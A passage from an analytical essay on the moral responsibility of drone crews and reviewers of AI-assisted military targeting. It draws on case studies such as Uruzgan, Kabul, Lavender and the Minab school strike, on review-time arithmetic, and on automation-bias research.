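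Lee met a wide range of reactions. One sensor operator held his breath for the half-minute that a missile took to reach a fighter on a motorbike, then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest. One very experienced crew member described feeling "absolutely cold" when striking. Another, whom Lee calls Jake, could lawfully hit either of two men but not both, and wondered what right he had to decide which would live another sixty years and have grandchildren. Most people fell somewhere in between. A racing heart shows that the operator is not bored, but of these three accounts, only Jake's describes someone weighing a reason.

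The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had earlier reached a similar view by a different route. *Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) starts from Aristotle's two conditions for holding people responsible, which are that nobody forced them and that they knew what they were doing. Screens threaten the second condition. If the enemy appears as data or a dot, the operator never sees the face that would make killing hard. But long surveillance lets the operator piece together the story of someone's life, which Coeckelbergh calls "empathic bridging". The same screen can therefore create moral distance and reduce it. Coeckelbergh relied on a handful of press interviews, so his argument shows that bridging is possible, but Lee's fieldwork is better evidence that it happens.

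One of those interviews was with Colonel D. Scott Brenton, a Reaper pilot who spoke of seeing mothers and fathers with their children, and kids playing soccer. *Drones, Distance, and Death* also quotes him as saying that he fires only when the women and children are not around, and that he feels "no emotional attachment to the enemy". Some readers will see this as disengagement, though the chapter suggests a comparison with a physician's professional detachment. By the standard used here, an operator can take account of the facts about a man without feeling grief for him, and the important point is that the children affect when Brenton fires.

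### An argument in The Psychologist, and 43 diaries

After Bandura's article appeared in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Lee (2017) wrote in to object in *Drone crews and moral engagement*. Lee said that 72 interviews and months of watching British crews at work did not fit Bandura's account. The crews operated under a rule of zero civilian casualties and had regularly turned down shots because of it. Sometimes this meant watching while soldiers on their own side remained under fire. Lee thought the crews' strain came from being morally engaged.

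Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, answered that soldiers can be morally committed to a mission while disengaging from the killing it requires. British crews also worked under stricter rules than American ones, and with troops on the ground. Bandura and Lee disagreed most directly about a sensor operator who had called Islamic State fighters "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against", because they executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura thought the operator was treating the enemy as subhuman.

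The remark fits both readings. To decide between them, it would help to know whether the operator would have held back on learning that one of the men on the screen was a captive whom the group had forced to carry supplies. If so, the operator hated what the fighters did and could still tell one man from another.

Each side's evidence has a weakness. Bandura's theory is hard to test because it allows people to be engaged in the mission but disengaged from the killing, so it fits a crew that cares deeply as well as one that doesn't. Lee interviewed people from a force that had granted him special access, and they had good reason to describe themselves as conscientious. They were also British, while most of Bandura's examples were American.

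Private diaries avoid some of these problems. Rauch and Ansari, in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, analysed 43 diaries by people in the US Air Force's drone programme, none written for researchers. They found what they call "distanciated intimacy", a one-sided closeness that comes from watching people's ordinary lives. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021) quotes several entries. One diarist wrote that the people on the screen "aren't that much different to us", since they fought with their spouses and smoked, and that apart from the clothes it could be the rural Midwest. On dull night shifts, another crew would fly over an area they had nicknamed Michigan to check on a flashy local they called Kim Kardashian and catch up on the latest "boy drama".

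Rauch and Ansari found no diarist who denied responsibility, which counts against part of Bandura's account. But some coped by thinking of the drone programme as a force for good, and others by concentrating on the job at hand, and both seem to closely resemble moral disengagement. Fourteen found no way to cope and left. People who keep diaries are probably more reflective than average, so the numbers may not apply to crews in general.

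The diaries and Lee's interviews make it hard to maintain that drone crews typically see only blips. But they also suggest that crews can misread the people they watch. The crew watching "Kim" had silent aerial footage, and they supplied the nickname and much of the drama themselves. Coeckelbergh's bridging also depends on imagining someone's life, which people can get wrong. A crew can imagine one stranger as a neighbour from the Midwest and mistake another for an insurgent on the basis of similar footage.

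### Uruzgan, February 2010

On February 21, 2010, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were travelling through Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan, where US special forces and Afghan troops were fighting near the village of Khod. A crew in Nevada followed the vehicles with a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, and reported to the special forces. The ground commander came to believe the vehicles held insurgents trying to outflank his men. Attack helicopters then fired missiles and rockets into the convoy, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. The official count was up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

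U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) says that Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's investigation, found that the ground commander had patiently let the situation develop for several hours. But the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading. The drone crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. The report also called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

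A transcript of the crew's conversations, made public in 2011, gives examples of this. Video analysts in Florida reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator disputed this, doubting that children would be out at that hour. When the pilot later told the ground controller about two possible children, the controller asked whether that meant "teenagers or toddlers", and the crew settled on adolescents. The controller answered that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous. When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban, although most Afghans pray at dawn.

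The analysts saw the fact relevant to the first condition, that a child was present, and it should have given everyone pause. The crew saw it too but argued it away. The report weakened as it passed from person to person, so the commander never received it in its original form and was weighing something much less troubling.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay that reconstructs the strike, notes that it became a central case for critics of remote warfare. It is an awkward case for them because the helicopter crews who fired were in the air above the road. An AC-130, a gunship with its crew aboard, had also been there until its commander warned at 5:31 that fuel was running low, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Having people closer did not correct the mistake, because everyone had already heard what the convoy was supposed to be.

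Others shared the fault with the drone crew. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* describes a series of failures at two command posts in Afghanistan that should have given the ground commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not hostile. In response to the findings, the US Air Force (2010) pointed to discrepancies in communication, experience and decision-making among forces on the ground as well as in the air. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers, some of them senior, and admonished two junior ones. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the crew, and approved new training that included standard terminology for use under stress.

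### Kabul, August 2021

The second failure happened despite better cameras and eleven more years of experience. On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone crew fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

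The military at first defended the strike. On September 17, after reporters challenged that account, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged a tragic mistake. Intelligence had warned that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla in its next attack. Surveillance teams spotted Ahmadi's car near a place they associated with the group and followed it for about eight hours. They saw him make stops and men load the car with what they took to be explosives. The New York Times found that he had been giving colleagues lifts and taking containers of water home.

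Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said told reporters that this was not at all obvious and that one would have to be looking for the child to notice. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

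It seems odd that eight hours of watching should leave people more confident of something false. Evidence supports the belief that a driver is an attacker only if attackers are more likely than civilians to produce it. In terms of odds, for a piece of evidence *E*:

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × *P*(*E* | attacker) / *P*(*E* | civilian)

Suppose, for illustration, the odds are 1 to 10 at the start of the day that the people being watched are attackers. The team then sees five things, such as a stop at a house or men loading containers, that are equally likely from civilians and attackers. The odds should still be 1 to 10 in the evening. But if the team expects an attack and treats each sighting as twice as likely from attackers, the odds double five times to 32 to 10, or about 76 percent. The team has become more certain without inventing or overlooking anything, even though the sightings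 gave it no evidence of an attack.

This limits what Lee's weeks of surveillance can achieve. Watching for longer helps if it could reveal evidence that would clear the man, and if the watchers would recognise it. Unlike a drone crew, a soldier who stopped Ahmadi's car could have asked what was in the containers and opened one. More hours of video do not make up for that difference.

The two investigated disasters show that neither a close view nor long observation proves that the operator meets the first condition. They cannot show how often crews misread a scene, since nobody investigates most strikes this way.

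### What an assessor should ask

An assessor should start with the picture the operator actually had. Manufacturers show their best footage, so the assessor needs recordings from ordinary missions, made with the same camera and zoom at the same time of day, and shown on the same screens the operator used. The assessor can then test whether viewers can tell a child from an adult, or a rifle from a shovel. The viewers must not know how the case ended, because anyone who has heard about the Kabul courtyard will search the video until they find the child.

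A camera zoomed in enough to show a man's hands leaves out the street behind him, so the assessor should ask who was watching the street. The crew can also miss people because of delay. The video reaches them late, and a missile may then fly for half a minute, long enough for a child to cross a yard. Walls hide people too. Tom's crew had weeks of video, but none of the inside of the farmhouse.

The next questions are about what the crew knew beyond the video. Crews get no sound from the ground and cannot talk to the people they watch. An assessor should ask what they knew about ordinary life in that district, such as when people travel, where they fetch water and how many of them drive the same car. Somebody on the team should be able to estimate how many innocent people there would look the same as the suspect on a given morning. This matters most in signature strikes, which select targets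 by their behaviour. The assessor should also find out why the crew began watching the suspect. If the crew doesn't know how strong the original tip was, it has to guess the starting odds, and its interpretation of everything it sees afterwards depends on that guess.

Contrary evidence needs its own record. For a past strike, the assessor can list every observation that suggested civilians were present and trace whom it reached, such as whether the person who gave the order was told about a child, and in what words. It also helps to ask the crew beforehand what would make them drop the target, because people who can't name anything are unlikely to notice it when it appears. To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended procedures and suggested a "red team", meaning people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. That is sensible, but colleagues can learn to ignore them, so it is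 useful to count how often their objections have led to a delayed or cancelled strike.

The last thing to check is the language on the radio and in the chat. The most dangerous words sound like description but already imply a judgment. "Military-aged male" is a standard term for a man who looks old enough to fight, and it covers most of the fathers in any village. A label that software has attached to a figure can mislead in the same way. Slang like Bandura's "jackpots" is ugly, and a unit that talks that way deserves a closer look, but it rarely misleads anyone about what is on the screen. Standard terminology, which McChrystal ordered after Uruzgan, helps only if it can express doubt, so that a "possible child" is still reported as a "possible child" at every level of command.

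An assessor can check this by comparing the video, the chat log and the radio recording. If the analysts typed "child" and the commander heard "adolescent", the assessor should find out who changed the word and what they had seen to justify the change.

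## Checking how much time and attention each decision gets

Drone crews and targeting staff need both time and alertness to replay a clip, ask who lives behind a wall or argue over whether a figure is a child. A Reaper crew may have all night to watch one man but be on its fourth twelve-hour shift in a row, while a well-rested analyst with a long list of targets may have less than a minute for each.

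### Hours, shifts and boredom

Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, surveyed 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members in 17 US squadrons, about half of everyone assigned to those squadrons. Some 39 percent worked more than 50 hours a week, and 82 percent were on evening or night shifts. Crews named understaffing, extra duties such as paperwork, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress, and described six-day weeks and cancelled leave. None ranked combat first. In a 2010 survey of 670 operators, crews also complained about the effort of staying alert to constant video and sound.

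These complaints are about staffing and rosters, which an air force can change. They also bear on attention, because people who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress, and trouble concentrating is one of the symptoms counted in that score. But Chappelle and colleagues only asked crews how they felt and didn't ask what they had missed on the screen. Half the crews didn't answer, and the busiest people may have been the least likely to respond.

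In laboratory tests, people's attention lapsed when they monitored something that rarely needed a response. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. After the first half hour they missed more of the jumps. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), by the engineer and former US Navy pilot Mary Cummings and colleagues, describes a test closer to drone work. Volunteers supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, while software did most of the work and needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time.

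Distraction did not always ruin the operators' performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and one of them did well by looking away and checking back at intervals. That strategy works when the system prompts the operator, but it would work much less well for noticing a child who runs into a courtyard, because no alert goes off. A record of eight hours of surveillance therefore shows how long the camera was pointed at a man, but the operator may have watched for only half that time.

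### One person, several aircraft

Armed forces would like one operator to supervise several aircraft. Engineers estimate how many with a quantity called fan-out. If an aircraft can fly unattended for a time *NT* (neglect time), and each intervention then takes a time *IT* (interaction time), one person can handle

*N* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

An aircraft that needs three minutes of attention after every nine minutes alone gives *N* = 4. The formula assumes that the aircraft need help one after another. In practice two may need it at once, so one has to wait, and the operator then has to remember what it was doing. When Cummings and Mitchell added these waiting times to the model in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

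Cummings and Guerlain had earlier tested the limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and understood less of what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

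This doesn't mean that one person can responsibly approve 12 strikes at once. The participants had to match missiles to targets, and nobody scored whether a target deserved to be hit. Judging that takes longer than changing a route. If the intervention in the example above takes 20 minutes instead of three, the formula gives 1.45 aircraft, or one in practice.

### From two thousand people to twenty

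Targeting software changes the numbers much more than multi-aircraft control does. The main American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan a strike within a single program. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The older cell needed more than 2,000 support staff.

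If both groups handled the same number of targets, human work per target fell by 99 percent. A target that once took 50 hours would now take 30 minutes.

That may be less alarming than it sounds, because much of the old work was probably clerical, such as moving coordinates from one program to another. Cutting that work doesn't in itself remove moral judgment, and it could leave more time for thinking. But the person who copied the coordinates might also have glanced at the picture and asked about the playground. The effect on judgment depends on how the 20 people use the time they save, and whether their commanders ask for more targets in that time.

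*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month. Senior US officials said that Maven picked out the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. That rate shows how many decisions the staff had to get through, but not how long anyone spent on each one, since many people worked in parallel and planners had listed many of the sites years before.

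### Gospel and Lavender

Public argument about time per target began with Israel's war in Gaza. Israel used two decision-support systems there. The Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to make sure the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

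The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Israel's automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI, among the tools whose risks to civilians the organization has assessed. An interviewee in Responsible Statecraft urged policymakers to press Israel on what its human review actually involves.

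Later reporting also cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues conclude from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin that the account of approvals within seconds was likely incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under its rules of engagement. If so, commanders exercised much of the moral judgment when they set that level, but knowing the level doesn't tell us how long anyone spent considering a particular man.

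The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers, and the denial comes from an institution defending itself. Whoever is right, the arithmetic shows how many people an army would need to review a list of this size properly. The last column assumes that reviewers work eight hours a day for 30 days and do nothing else.

| Time per person on the list | Total for 37,000 people | Reviewers needed to finish in 30 days |
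|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 77 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | about 308 |

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve a list of 37,000 in less than a month. At 30 minutes each, the work would take that person more than six years, but 77 reviewers could finish it in about a month. An army with thousands of intelligence staff could find that many, so the length of the list doesn't by itself force reviewers to limit each check to 20 seconds. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. Checking only that each target is male would catch only the mistakes where the target was a woman.

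### Restraint when every strike is lawful

Giving reviewers more time per target would not limit the number of targets. The laws of war don't require an army to strike every target it lawfully can. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral reasons, sometimes because a strike wasn't worth the effort, and sometimes because they couldn't reach them all.

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that software weakens this last limit. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives an example in which people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If the army strikes as many as it can, destruction rises towards the maximum the law allows, even though each strike is legal. Shereshevsky and Shany describe this as a loss of the principle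 of restraint.

An approver can judge each target well without considering whether there are too many strikes overall. Suppose an officer carefully checks 50 targets in a day, refuses the unlawful ones and would have noticed a child in any of the pictures. Nobody has asked that officer whether the approved strikes are too many for one day. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes a division of labour in British targeting that would allow someone to raise such a question. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers "should we?" A lawful strike might still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, or lose the trust of local people. No fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question, so it is probably the easier one to skip when many targets are waiting.

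Shereshevsky concedes that the argument is theoretical. Two armies that hate each other might cause as much destruction without the software. It also seems odd to call it restraint when an army spares a bridge only because nobody had time to find it, since that isn't a moral decision. But a staff that can prepare only two strikes a week has to ask which two matter most, a kind of weighing that a staff with 50 strikes ready every morning can skip.

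The Iran campaign offers weak evidence that this happens. According to O'Connor, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington by July that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". If so, US forces spared few of the sites on it. But planners may have listed only the sites they already thought worth hitting.

As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter rule on civilian harm for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected harm passed a fixed threshold, or allow it only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

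### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified by name 157 people who died there, including 123 children, none older than 13. The US government has not officially accepted responsibility, but military investigators preliminarily found in March that American forces had hit the school by mistake, according to The New York Times (2026).

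The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, but officers at Central Command set the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* notes that intelligence officers are expected to check older data against newer images. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note got lost between systems that didn't communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The school also had years of photographs of its pupils online.

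Accounts of AI's part in this differ. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The base was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

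Later reports gave software a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review named flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this, but its headline greatly overstates what the officials said. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion, not a finding. According to The New York Times, Anthropic's language model Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

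The accounts are compatible, and none describes an AI mistaking a picture of a school for a barracks. It seems more likely that people left a wrong entry in a database, Maven recommended the site based on that entry, and people approved the recommendation without comparing old and new images. In that case the software passed on a human mistake and perhaps made a careful check seem unnecessary. This is a reconstruction, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. Central Command had held an initial version since April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

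The United States had years to find the school, but time ran short in the weeks before the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in those weeks. CNN reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of speed. Trump officials had also sidelined a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian deaths, according to ProPublica, leaving less scrutiny before attacks.

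Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Software can compare every new satellite image with the last one and flag a new wall, so this could help, unless the software takes its labels from the same outdated database.

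### The hearing in Washington

On September 16, 2026, five witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the U.S. House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, Oliverio reports. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

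One of them, Carnegie's Steven Feldstein, was more specific, telling O'Connor in November that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and make sure a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. This is the informed opinion of a former State Department official, but he didn't say how many minutes operators get. The units that reviewed the targets could supply that figure from their logs, but none of them sent a witness.

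### Computing a time budget

An assessor can calculate roughly how long reviewers have for each decision:

*t* = (*R* × *H* × *f*) / (*N* × *k*)

Here *R* is the number of reviewers on a shift, *H* is the hours each reviewer works, and *f* is the share of those hours they can spend reviewing. *N* is the number of decisions in the shift, and *k* is the number of people who must separately review each decision. Cummings and Guerlain's suggested limit of 70 percent is a sensible ceiling for *f*. The true figure may be lower for reviewers who also have the kind of paperwork drone crews complain about.

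In a hypothetical unit, 12 reviewers work ten-hour shifts and spend 70 percent of their time reviewing, which gives 84 hours of review per shift. If 400 targets arrive per shift, each gets an average of 12.6 minutes, or 6.3 minutes from each of two people if the rules require a second look.

The assessor then needs to know how long a proper review takes, and can find out by listing the necessary checks and timing experienced reviewers as they do them without a deadline. Suppose they need 25 minutes: six to read the file, five to compare old and new images, four to search for schools and clinics nearby, five to look at who is there now, and five to consider whether the strike is worth the harm. At that pace, the unit can review about 200 targets per shift with one reviewer each, or 100 with two. Its commander can find more reviewers, accept fewer targets, or stop claiming that a person has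 judged every strike.

For urgent strikes, the deadline may matter more than staffing. Suppose a truck will leave in four minutes. The crew needs 90 seconds for the weapon checklist, the analysts' latest message takes 30 seconds to arrive, and a call to abort would take 45 seconds to get through. That leaves 75 seconds for judgment. The abort call is included because a refusal that arrives after the launch may be too late to change anything.

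An average can hide periods when reviewers have much less time for each decision. This happens if, for example, 300 of a unit's 400 targets arrive in the first few hours of a ten-hour period. The assessor should therefore repeat the calculation for the busiest hour and for the night shift, when reviewers are tired and fewer may be on duty.

Targeting software can record when a reviewer opens a file and when they approve it, so the signs of too little time are often easy to find. A reviewer who approves a file 40 seconds after opening it can't have watched all of the three-minute clip it contains. If reviewers spend as long on an isolated missile launcher as on a house in a crowded street, they are probably following a routine. If the number of targets doubles and the same people still finish on time, they have dropped some part of the review, and the assessor should find out which. Another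 bad sign is that requests for newer images or a second opinion become rarer as the queue grows, because reviewers with enough time will sometimes delay a decision to get them.

A quick approval can be justified, for example if the reviewer studied the same site the day before or colleagues spent a week on the file. But somebody must have examined the evidence. An assessor can test this by picking approved targets at random and asking who checked the date of the newest image, and when.

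## Checking whether the operator defers to the machine's advice

An operator with a clear picture and twenty minutes to study it may still approve a strike mainly because the software recommended it. The third condition therefore requires the operator to weigh the machine's advice instead of just adopting it. People can fail this condition by trusting the machine too much (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative (algorithm aversion).

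Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by firing at a man because the software mislabeled his shovel as a rifle. An error of omission happens when the operator misses something the machine failed to flag. For example, a crew may stop looking for civilians if the software estimates that a strike would harm none.

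Agreeing with a machine does not by itself show bias. If a system is always right, an officer who accepts every recommendation makes no mistakes, but nobody can tell from the record whether that officer would notice a wrong recommendation. A useful test therefore has to include some wrong advice. The tests below concern facts, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, and not whether shooting it down would be right.

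### Two mistaken shootdowns

American Patriot batteries fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down two friendly jets in separate accidents, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They describe how an error in an automated decision aid led to further human and machine failures, which an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings made worse.

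According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

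This looks like automation bias, but the crew were also following their US Army training. Kahn and colleagues point out that when standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior decision-makers are at fault, not a biased operator. If a unit accepts everything its software recommends, an assessor should read the unit's manual before blaming its operators.

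The other disaster is harder to classify. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Georgia Tech (2026) lists the shootdown among past accidents in a discussion of automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithm aversion. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own wrong judgment.

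The US Navy's official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and identified it as an F-14 fighter. So the crew misread correct data. But they had to interpret the altitudes and codes that Aegis supplied; they did not overrule a message that the plane was an airliner. Fogarty thought stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an attack from the air.

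Like the drone crew in Uruzgan, the crew using Aegis expected an enemy and interpreted the evidence to fit. The case illustrates how little a correct machine helps people who have already made up their minds. It is a poor example of algorithm aversion because nothing here suggests that the crew distrusted Aegis.

We can't tell from either disaster which failure is more common, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew rightly ignores a false alarm. Experiments, unlike inquiries, can repeat the same situation with different advice, but their results conflict, at least on first reading.

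### Advice that nobody can check

Some of the most worrying results come from a task in which people could check the machine's advice only against their own memory. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight greyscale images in about five seconds. A symbol on each image marked it as containing either enemy fighters or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it contained enemies or allies. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to launch a missile or withdraw.

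Each participant did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible. The participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random, and they never learned which of their answers had been right.

The first experiment involved 135 people in a laboratory. They reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed with them, and almost always kept it when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed.

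The results were worse in the second experiment, which tested 423 people online. Participants reversed 67.3 percent of the identifications that the robot disputed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Accuracy could fall this low because the robot disagreed at random, so about 65 percent of its objections were to correct identifications.

These drops in accuracy apply only to the trials in which the robot disagreed, about half of the total. If its agreement left accuracy roughly unchanged, the random advice lowered participants' overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

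The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, a life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. In the second, people deferred 67.9 percent of the time to an animated humanoid and 65.1 percent of the time to an inert machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. The result could therefore apply to ordinary targeting software, which has no face. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more often. On a five-point scale, participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 and their own 2.85, though they had seen no evidence of its ability.

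It is tempting to call this laziness, but deferring can be the sensible thing to do. Suppose that an operator is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *m*, that they make their mistakes independently, and that "enemy" and "civilian" are equally likely beforehand. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

*m*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*))

This probability is more than one half whenever *m* is greater than *p*. An operator who is right 72 percent of the time and disagrees with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time should think it 78 percent likely that the machine is right. If the machine's advice is random, *m* is 0.5 and the figure drops to 28 percent. The participants could not tell which kind of machine they had, and they mistakenly assumed it was a good one. Given that assumption, it made sense to change their answers, and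 they did so mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, people who changed their answers had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

Whether to fire depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on who is more likely to be right. Suppose the operator sees civilians and a machine that is right 90 percent of the time reports fighters. Given the disagreement, the probability that the machine is right is 78 percent. Someone who thinks a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good would need that probability to be above 90 percent before firing. For that person, the disagreement is a reason to hold fire and look again, even though the machine is more accurate than the operator.

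The participants showed a little of this caution. They were less willing to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than a first answer of "enemy", which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. But when the robot disagreed, participants' final decision about the missile still went against their own first identification in 61.9 percent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 percent in the second.

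These experiments don't show how often a Reaper crew would defer to the machine. The participants came from a university and the internet, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real target identification. A crew can zoom in, replay the clip or ask an analyst, while the participants could only try to remember a symbol that had vanished. The experiments are most relevant to the parts of a recommendation that a crew can't check. In the pickup truck example, the crew can look for a child in the cab, but if they weren't on shift the day before, they can't judge for themselves whether this is the truck that carried the mortar team.

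### Advice that people can check

Horowitz and Kahn gave people a better chance to catch mistakes. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by features such as tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then did ten rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to answer. They could see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but an obstruction could hide a feature completely in the five harder ones.

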